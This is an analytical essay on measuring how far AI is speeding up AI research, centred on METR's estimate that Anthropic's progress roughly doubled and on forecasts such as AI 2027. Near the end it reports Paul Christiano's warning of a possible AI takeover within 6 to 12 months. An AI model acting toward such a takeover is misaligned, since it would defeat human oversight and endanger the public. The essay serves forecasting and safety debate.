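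Anthropic has also tested Claude on the judgment that people still supply. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5.

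Anthropic had picked moments when people had chosen badly, which made it easier for the models to beat them. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is still informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. But the test doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, and someone would still have to know when to follow its suggestions.

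### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition allows for a good deal of help. When OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed human intervention more than half the time. Because that figure covers only the successes, working out how much time the agents save would also require knowing how many tasks they failed and how long people spent helping with the ones they completed. An agent may save a researcher very little time if she has to read everything it did before she can see what went wrong.

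Ramez Naam reads the OpenAI chart as flat, with models reliably completing only 15-minute research tasks without help. This doesn't contradict the claim about the intern, which allows for human help. But if he is right, the chart is some evidence against the view that each new model takes over much longer pieces of research.

Anthropic's session data seem to show the opposite, even though Anthropic also counts a session as a failure if a person has to correct the agent. The companies sort tasks differently, OpenAI by the time a person would need and Anthropic by difficulty. Both also measure only the work their staff choose to hand over. As models improve, researchers may give them messier 15-minute tasks that they used to do themselves, which would hold the success rate down even though the models had become more useful. At Anthropic, the success rate could rise without better models if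 staff learned to describe open-ended problems more clearly.

Testing each new model on the same set of past research tasks would separate improvements in the models from changes in staff habits. The companies could keep the tasks secret and publish only the scores. They would have to replace some tasks from time to time, since the training data might contain the answers if it included the company's own code and documents.

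## The pace of capability gains measured directly

Test scores measure the output of AI research more directly than staff surveys and code counts, which measure its inputs. If a company's models gain points on a benchmark index faster than they used to, its progress has sped up, however productive its employees think they are. The scores reflect faster coding as well as failed experiments and waits for chips. They also reflect new staff, better data and lucky discoveries, so on their own they don't show how much of a speed-up AI caused.

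### Finding a change of pace

The usual method is to plot each model's score against its date and fit a line that can bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time in years and t₀ is the date of the bend. Scores rise by b points a year before the bend and by b + c afterwards, so the overall acceleration is (b + c)/b. If a company's models gained 15 points a year before the bend and 24 after it, the acceleration would be 1.6x.

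A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the bend is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a fit for each number it has to estimate. A bend adds two numbers, its date and its size. With scores for 20 models, the criterion favours the bent line only if those scores are more than 20 times as probable under it as under the straight line.

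Epoch AI also fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to all other models. It fits several curves on which progress speeds up gradually as well. The choice of shape can change the estimated acceleration a good deal. Suppose a company's pace rose steadily from 10 points a year in March 2024 to 20 in October 2026. Its pace would have doubled, but its average would have risen only 1.4x, from about 13 points a year before October 2025 to 18 afterwards.

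A one-time jump causes the opposite error. A company might release a model every three months and normally gain 10 points a year, but get a single extra gain of 6 points with the third of five models. A line fitted to the five scores would rise by about 17 points a year, which looks like a 1.7x acceleration. The pace is the same before and after the jump, and a few more models would make that clear.

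### What public models show

The last clear change in the pace of gains in the public record came in early 2024. From then through September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 14 to 16 points a year. The lower figure is Epoch AI's trend since September 2024. The higher one is the average annual gain between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167 in September 2026).

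If AI had doubled the pace of the whole industry by autumn 2025, the best public score should have risen by about 30 points over the following year, but it rose by roughly half that. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace of progress did not lastingly change.

Public scores can lag behind what companies have built, because an index of public models goes by release dates and companies can hold a finished model back for months. Suppose a company used to release its models as soon as it finished them, and a year later waits three months. Twelve months of progress then take 15 months to appear, so the company's pace looks 20% slower than it is.

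*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a model already answers nearly every question on a test correctly, its successor can't score much higher, however much more capable it is.

### Anthropic's estimates and its unreleased models

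Anthropic has estimated its own acceleration in recent system cards. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was 1.5x or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR's assessment. Infobae reports an estimate of 1.7x in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9x using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

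The rise from 1.5x to 1.9x shows how much the estimate depends on the newest models, since the last point in a short series has a large effect on the slope of the trend. It doesn't show that Anthropic sped up further during the autumn, because the first figure is a lower limit, the estimates presumably share most of their data, and METR's confidence interval covers all three.

The public models alone show a jump that might or might not be followed by slower progress. Three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, continue the steeper line. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Brinsa explains that METR found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump because these models stayed on the steeper line.

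METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and removes the distortion caused by changes in release delays. It also fits the question better, because a model can start speeding up research on that day, even if it is never released.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

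Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, along with sample tasks and how much its agents had spent on them. METR also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It read internal documents about research that AI had done by itself, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic excluded especially sensitive topics from the interviews and refused a few requests for data.

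METR relied heavily on Anthropic's own experts. The two employees it worked with most closely did some of the analysis, and METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring research acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The most important scores therefore come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has repeated the tests.

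A marked speed-up would have been surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report published by uncutnews.ch, explains that improvements become harder to find and that much progress depends on larger training runs. To speed up overall, a company would probably have to expand its other research inputs to a remarkable degree.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also wrote that Anthropic had apparently made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, or about twice the earlier pace.

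METR also gave a broader judgement based on all the evidence it had seen, including what Anthropic removed before publication. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and some of their colleagues disagreed with the estimate.

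### Why more training compute doesn't explain it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but it had also used more in 2025 than in 2024. Steady growth in compute adds about the same number of points every year, so compute could make the line steeper only by growing faster.

Training compute would have had to grow much faster to explain the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. If AECI points are the same size and Anthropic's earlier pace was 15 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be 28.5 points a year. The extra 13.5 points would require three more doublings of compute every year, so if compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow 32-fold. METR had Anthropic's compute records and would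 almost certainly have noticed a change of that size.

This rules out larger training runs as the main cause, but not more compute for experiments, which affects how quickly researchers find better algorithms.

### How much the result depends on the analysis

The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration vary with the models and the assumptions that go into them.

| Estimate | Overall acceleration |
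|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x (1.5x–2.8x) |
| METR, other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1x–2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x–3x) |

The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most fitted the data about equally well.

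Whether the pace of gains appears to change depends on how the scale is spaced. Suppose a company's best model could solve half of benchmark A in 2024, half of the harder benchmark B in 2025, and half of the still harder benchmark C in 2026. If B is 10 points harder than A and C is 20 points harder than B, the pace doubled. If both gaps are 15 points, the pace stayed the same. The test results show which benchmarks are harder, but they give much less information about how much harder, so the estimated gaps depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Height doesn't have this problem, because a centimetre is the same length everywhere on the ruler.

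Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9x to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make its starting pace look too slow and the 1.9x too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading and the estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be better.

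The acceleration is the later pace divided by the earlier one, so a slow start would inflate it. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. An acceleration of 1.9x would fall to 1.6x if Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than its pace in those years, and to just under 1.4x, about what METR gets from all developers' models, if it was 40% faster.

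Anthropic's line can also be steeper while the public frontier advances at a steady pace. If Anthropic's score rose by 28.5 points in a year, as in the earlier example, and the best public score rose by 15, Anthropic gained 13.5 points on the frontier. Some of those 13.5 points could have come from catching up with competitors, and some from unreleased models ahead of anything public. A company that is catching up can move faster than the frontier, partly because it knows from its competitors' products what is possible. The more of the gain that came from catching up, the less we can infer from the 1.9x about how soon anyone will reach the next milestone.

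NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's warning that the speed-up measured by the AECI might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Companies can train a model on thousands of such tasks and reward it for correct answers, so it would be unsurprising if the model improved fastest on them. If Anthropic's pace had doubled on these tasks but stayed the same on others, and research needed both equally, the acceleration that mattered for research would be closer to 1.5x.

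METR also gave two reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and growth in the AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were becoming in practice. A bent line can't show the recent rise because its slope is constant after October 2025. If progress has been speeding up all year, the pace in October 2026 is above the 1.9x average.

The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good. Nearly every estimate is well above 1x, and the steeper slope has continued over several models. The evidence for a full doubling is much weaker, since reasonable analyses produce both 1.4x and 1.9x. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant.

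### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from using AI in research. With an acceleration of 1.9x, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so the acceleration due to AI is about 1.7x. A logarithmic split gives about the same figure. The remaining 20% would have made Anthropic faster without any help from AI.

This calculation combines a 1.9x average over the year since October 2025 with an 80% share that describes only the end of that year. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. If AI's share of the extra progress rose steadily from 30% to 80%, it averaged 55%, and AI contributed about half a year of the extra 0.9 years. The 1.7x is better understood as a rough estimate of AI's effect at the end of the year than over the whole year.

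METR reached the 80% partly by elimination. As Rodriguez puts it, a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but couldn't explain why it lasted. Economists' growth models give this argument some support. Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. A company then hires enough people at once to double the pace of software progress, and its staff grows at the old rate from then on. Because the researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, software progress a year later is only about 1.4 times as fast as before the hiring.

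After a burst of hiring in late 2025, a slowdown should therefore have been visible by October 2026, but the unreleased models show none. Still, a year is a short time to distinguish a temporary acceleration from a lasting one, especially with a few models whose scores are uncertain. Hiring could also explain a lasting acceleration if Anthropic's staff kept growing faster than before. Brinsa reports that one of the employees METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

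The interviews also suggest how AI might be speeding up progress. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Staff also described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training. METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but hard to interpret.

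### Whether researchers have sped up enough

AI can double the pace of overall progress only if it speeds up researchers by much more. Cotra works backwards from the doubling and estimates that algorithmic progress has to be about 2.5x to 3x as fast. She lowers the bottom of this range to 2x because AI may have caused less than a full doubling. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or 4x to 9x.

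Even that is only enough at the start. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, AI would need to multiply researchers' speed, not their number, by about 10, although she considers this very uncertain.

Her figure is close to the 12x that Anthropic's employees report, though METR had little confidence in those answers, and far above Thomas Kwa's estimate of about 2.5x from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. Uplift could have grown since then, but a rise from 2.5x to 10x between June and October would be extraordinary. It seems more likely that AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, that the acceleration is smaller than 2x, or that something else has multiplied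 the researchers' efforts.

More compute for experiments is an obvious possible explanation for the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy the chips to test them. When he allows for a matching increase in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but his argument is about research compute.

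Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If compute follows its old trend, labour has to increase 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, and 7.4-fold to make it 3 times as fast. But if labour and compute increase by the same factor, each only has to increase 2.5- to 3-fold. That is close to Kwa's estimate of the uplift, so the two kinds of evidence no longer conflict.

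In this example, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up in software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that 55% applies only to the four fifths that METR credits to AI, AI's direct share of the whole acceleration is 44%. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

His argument starts from what a company would want to do, but a company can't always get the chips it wants. METR also had access to compute figures in many areas and still arrived at 80%. But the disagreement may be partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused most of the speed-up, since without it Anthropic would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. This matters to a government deciding how to slow AI research, because a limit on research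 compute could then remove much of the acceleration even if everyone kept using AI.

The next table gives the acceleration attributable to AI under both shares. Tadepalli puts AI's direct share below 50%, so the last column is an upper limit on the acceleration his view implies.

| Overall acceleration | Where it comes from | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.08x | 1.05x |
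| 1.3x | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x | All developers' models | 1.32x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 3x | High end of METR's judgement | 2.6x | 2x |

The main estimate depends more on the size of the overall acceleration than on AI's share of it. Changing AI's share from 80% to 50% lowers the estimate from 1.72x to 1.45x, while using the trend for all developers instead of Anthropic's own lowers it to 1.32x. Making both changes lowers it to 1.2x. Another year of scores could considerably narrow the uncertainty about the overall acceleration, but separating AI's contribution from those of hiring and research compute would require Anthropic's internal records.

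### Whether a bottleneck will slow it down

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, data, and compute for training and experiments that might stop the acceleration, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. A limit in any of these areas could keep faster research from producing much progress. METR therefore thought there was a significant risk that further gains in capability would lead to even faster progress.

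This is the least certain of METR's main conclusions. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and said it wasn't confident in its current view. The Indian Express reports that METR called the flow of information it received "relatively narrow." According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had strong evidence of ample supplies or only found no sign of a shortage.

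Even without a bottleneck, progress might not accelerate further. Anthropic could continue at twice its old pace for a year. For the pace to rise again, AI would have to add to researchers' output faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. METR's data on autonomous research provide more direct evidence on this than the AECI does, because people's time limits how much AI can add while it works mainly as an assistant.

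### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic didn't control METR's conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

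The missing evidence matters less for the pace of progress, where readers can see the AECI result and several alternatives to it. After seeing everything, METR judged the pace to be about 2x, close to the published 1.9x, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have changed its estimate much. The 80% figure is much harder to assess. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, and a reader who finds Tadepalli's objection persuasive can't check how METR dealt with research compute.

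Publishing the evidence might not have settled the argument. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Outside experts could at least have tested those interpretations against other data. METR acknowledges that without the evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

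Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he acknowledged that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to put a number on the effect. According to his summary of METR's view, AI still needs people for the most important contributions to model training, but development could by default accelerate further. He also said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of withholding so much.

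His agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be, because Anthropic and METR both use the same internal scores. If those scores exaggerate the change of pace, both estimates will be too high. Anthropic's promised analysis of its own progress will have the same limitation unless it includes new kinds of evidence. An outside group could provide a stronger check by running its own private tests on Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025, including the unreleased ones. If the newer models improved equally fast on questions that Anthropic had never seen, tuning to familiar benchmarks could no longer explain the steeper line.

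## Measured figures set beside the speed-ups that forecasts require

The table pairs each requirement with the closest reported figure in the same unit. No current measurement of coding uplift or the software progress multiplier covers a whole company, so the first three rows contain estimates.

| Requirement | Unit | Needed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Coding uplift | 20x–32x | 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate, August 2026) |
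| Powerful AI by March 2027 | Speed-up of engineers, September 2026 | About 5x | 2x (the same estimate) |
| *AI 2027*'s path | Software progress multiplier, November 2026 | About 3.4x | 2x–3x (Cotra's estimate) |
| METR's survey question | Overall acceleration over 2018–2024, averaged over two years | 3x | 3.8x for one year at Anthropic, 2x for public models |
| Anthropic's policy | Overall acceleration over the fastest period without much AI help | 2x | 1.9x (METR, against March 2024 to October 2025) |
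| OpenAI's Critical level | Overall acceleration over 2024, for several months | 5x | About 1x for OpenAI's released models |

The 3.4x figure assumes steady growth from the scenario's 1.5x in early 2026 to its 5x in March 2027. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, which the company calls an overstatement, is probably the highest defensible figure for coding uplift, and it is well below 20x.

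METR's survey question concerns two years of progress at 3x the 2018–2024 pace, which equals six years of progress at that pace. METR's superforecasters gave this an 8% chance of happening before 2029. If the pace doubled in early 2024, Anthropic made 3.8 of the six years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, and it would make the other 2.2 in the following year even if it slowed to 2.2x. But public models have kept to about 2x, which yields only four years of progress in two, so the answer depends on whether the question counts Anthropic's progress or only that of public models.

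### Why 12x doesn't belong beside 20x or 2x

Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This figure can't be compared directly with the 20x an AC requires or with Anthropic's threshold of 2x, because both are in different units from it.

The 12x figure covers everything a researcher does, whereas the 20x figure covers only coding. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the researcher could become 12 times as productive only if the rest of the work, such as reading, planning and arguing, also went at least 6 times as fast. An AI can qualify as an AC without speeding up that other work.

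Comparing the 12x uplift that staff report with the 2x threshold for overall progress makes the opposite mistake, because a gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. If labour and compute contribute equally and software accounts for half of progress, 12 times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. So if the staff are exactly right, Anthropic is slightly over its threshold. By the same calculation, an AI-driven pace of 1.7x corresponds to a researcher uplift of just under 6x, about half of what the staff report.

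### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about many quantities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario. When they grouped the quantities by category, they found progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and they settled on roughly 65%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

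The figures behind the average varied widely. Revenue at the leading developers was at 80%, while AI's uplift to software research was at only 17%. The scenario was therefore doing worst on the quantity that its later chapters depend on.

Part of that shortfall came from the starting point, because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since concluded that AI was helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. For example, if the scenario had uplift rising from 1.15x to 1.5x in a year, and real uplift rose from 1.05x to 1.2x, the real gain would be 0.15, nearly half of the predicted 0.35. But measured from the scenario's starting value of 1.15x, the gain would be only 0.05, or 14% of the prediction.

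The scenario fits the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence into 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take even longer, before counting any help from AI, because they thought growth in chips and staff would slow.

A preliminary update in July raised the 65% to about 75%, and in August the range was put at 70% to 90%, with uplift still far behind the other measures. Lifland and colleagues, who made the August estimate, had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, which may explain some of the increase. They thought the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, and the mid-2026 chapter less so. For example, China didn't appear to have merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

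### From "twice as fast" to five months ahead

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They based this on the AI-driven pace of 1.7x that they had derived from METR's estimates. A five-month lead implies that the scenario reaches this level in about April 2027.

The 1.7x figure is for overall progress and the scenario's multipliers are for software progress alone, so they can't be compared directly. If software accounts for half of progress, 1.7x overall means that software progress is 2.4 times as fast. The scenario passes 2.4x in about July 2026, which would put Anthropic four months behind the scenario.

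But those multipliers compare research with AI to research without it at the same moment, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past. In the scenario, a year of rapid research uses up many easy improvements, so progress speeds up relative to the past by less than the multiplier. If software efficiency normally triples each year and β, which sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, is 0.5, the 5x multiplier of March 2027 makes software progress only about 2.5 times as fast as it used to be.

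On this basis the scenario first reaches 1.7x overall in late December 2026, or in late March 2027 with β at 0.75. Anthropic would then be six weeks to four and a half months ahead of the scenario, so the AI Futures Project's five months is plausible but close to the top of what this rough calculation gives. The lead also depends on METR's inputs. If the overall acceleration is 1.4x and AI caused half of it, AI's contribution is 1.2x and software progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is less than the scenario had in early 2026.

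### The extrapolations to 2027

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
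| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-driven explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line projection for research taste assumes that AI won't speed up research any further. The update gives two dates for it, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. The one in September 2027 is about 10 months after the forecast. If the recent pace is 1.9 times the old one, those 10 months contain 19 months of progress at the old pace. The same progress would take until the end of December 2027 if the acceleration were only 1.4x, and until June 2028 if there were none. The 1.9x acceleration therefore brings the date forward by about nine months. The rest of the forecast depends on how close AI's taste already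 is to that of the best researchers, which is much harder to measure.

The method based on ECI points assumes that the uplift from each extra point will keep rising steadily, as it must have done recently. It gives a date of December 2027 if the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate. If almost all of the speed-up from AI has come in the past year, growth has been steeper and the date is July.

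Extending the staff's self-reports gives the latest date, even though those reports are probably too high. Lifland and colleagues say that the self-reports may be too optimistic, but that using an exponential to extend them may be too cautious.

Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but it assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Growth models have left that question open.

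The most elaborate method gives the earliest date. Lifland and colleagues discarded the AI Futures Model simulations that didn't match METR's estimate, which removed nearly all of them. Even with inputs from Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, the model's August version had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

The remaining simulations are unusual in other ways too. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only simulations in which AI's contribution was 1.2x in May, and the SAR arrived later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the gain above 1x doubled every 3.3 months, and in most of the simulations kept earlier it had grown faster than that.

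Filtering on exactly 1.7x also gives METR's uncertain estimate too much weight. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of an AI-driven pace near 1.3x and a 4% chance of one near 1.7x, and METR's evidence is three times as likely if the true figure is 1.7x than if it is 1.3x. The odds would still favour 1.3x by 5 to 3. One could reply that a model that gave such a low probability to what happened shouldn't be trusted much on which pace was likely. Lifland and colleagues looked for what they had got wrong and reached no firm conclusion, which is also a reason to doubt the filtered model's dates.

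The methods agree fairly well, but most use either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic's staff as their main input, so an error in either could shift several dates at once.

All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, their median dates for an AC, an easier milestone, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

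### Behind in August, ahead in November

In August, Lifland and colleagues graded progress since April 2025 by averaging several kinds of progress, but their November update covered only how much AI was speeding up research. A company's models can be less capable than forecast even while the company is improving them faster than forecast.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, progress by November 2026 would match the scenario's progress by June 2026. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR matches the scenario's figure for April 2027. If both estimates are right, AI helps more at a given level of ability than *AI 2027* assumed. Ryan Greenblatt had already moved towards this view in Redwood Research's post on software tasks, where he wrote that AI seemed more useful "at a lower level of capability" than he had thought.

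New evidence also played a part, since the August forecasts came before METR had reported on Anthropic's unreleased models.

In December 2025, the estimate of early speed-ups led the AI Futures Project to move its dates later, and in November 2026 it led the project to move them earlier. If METR's estimate is right, AI has already helped more than the project expected, but if it is too high, the August picture may still be more accurate.

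### Other readings of the same evidence

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at "not so far under" 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. He agrees that forecasts should have become shorter, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

He also asks why a few points on a chart of Anthropic's scores should change anyone's views so much, given what the companies had been saying about their own progress. He thinks much of the November revision corrected an earlier failure to listen to them. But the companies benefit from appearing to progress quickly, so waiting for METR to examine the data wasn't unreasonable.

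Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that, although the lower figure of 1.2x for AI's contribution falls inside his range. The figures in his April post for Redwood Research on Claude Mythos Preview imply that a true fourfold gain in productivity would have moved his median date for an AC to roughly August 2027. Under the usual assumptions, METR's 1.7x implies a gain at least that large. If Greenblatt accepted both the estimate and the conversion, he would have to bring his date forward by more than two years.

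Cotra points out that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she doesn't treat this as settled. She thinks the debate most urgently needs much more and much better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming of these warnings. He gave three talks in November, which Zvi identifies in *AI #196* as the Hinton lectures, and a long interview to Dwarkesh Patel. Speaking for himself, not OpenAI, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. In the interview he described a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better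 shape.

If the acceleration is steep, the two ends of Christiano's range of six to 12 months represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose the pace is now 2x and doubles every three months. Six months would then bring 2.2 years of progress at the old rate, and 12 months would bring almost 11. At a constant 2x, six months would bring one year of progress and 12 months would bring two. Even a small chance of the steep path would be a strong reason to pause, so Christiano's warning doesn't require that path to be likely.

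Christiano's six-month warning is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, according to Mother Jones. Most of them think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. These people form a small circle (Cotra and Christiano are married), and many of them are responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

### The case for much later dates

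A forecaster can accept METR's estimate and still expect to wait decades. If a SAR is 30 years away at the old pace, permanently doubling that pace makes it 15 years away. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive after October 2070, and Halstead's gave a 10% chance of arrival after January 2050. Forecasts this wide allow for obstacles that nobody has yet identified, which one year of faster benchmark gains can't rule out.

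In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with records of how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than those forecasts imply. The gap was also widening, because from June to October the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. Naam blames the benchmarks, which need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He thinks this favours tidy problems over ordinary work.

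In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt also found that the tasks AI can manage are shorter when chosen at random from work inside AI companies than when taken from METR's tests. But he put the difference at a factor of 2 or 3 and saw no sign that it was growing rapidly. Naam uses autumn data that Greenblatt did not yet have, which could explain some of their disagreement.

Naam's evidence also contradicts METR's less directly than it seems to. METR examined only Anthropic, while Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail of this kind. And AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers, which can raise their output without lengthening the tasks AI completes alone.

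Past forecasts suggest that AI progress tends to be faster than most people predict, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

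He suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Anthropic predicted powerful AI about two years in advance, so the same adjustment gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031. However, people who underestimated 18 months of steady gains could still be right that the gains won't compound.

### What divides the forecasters

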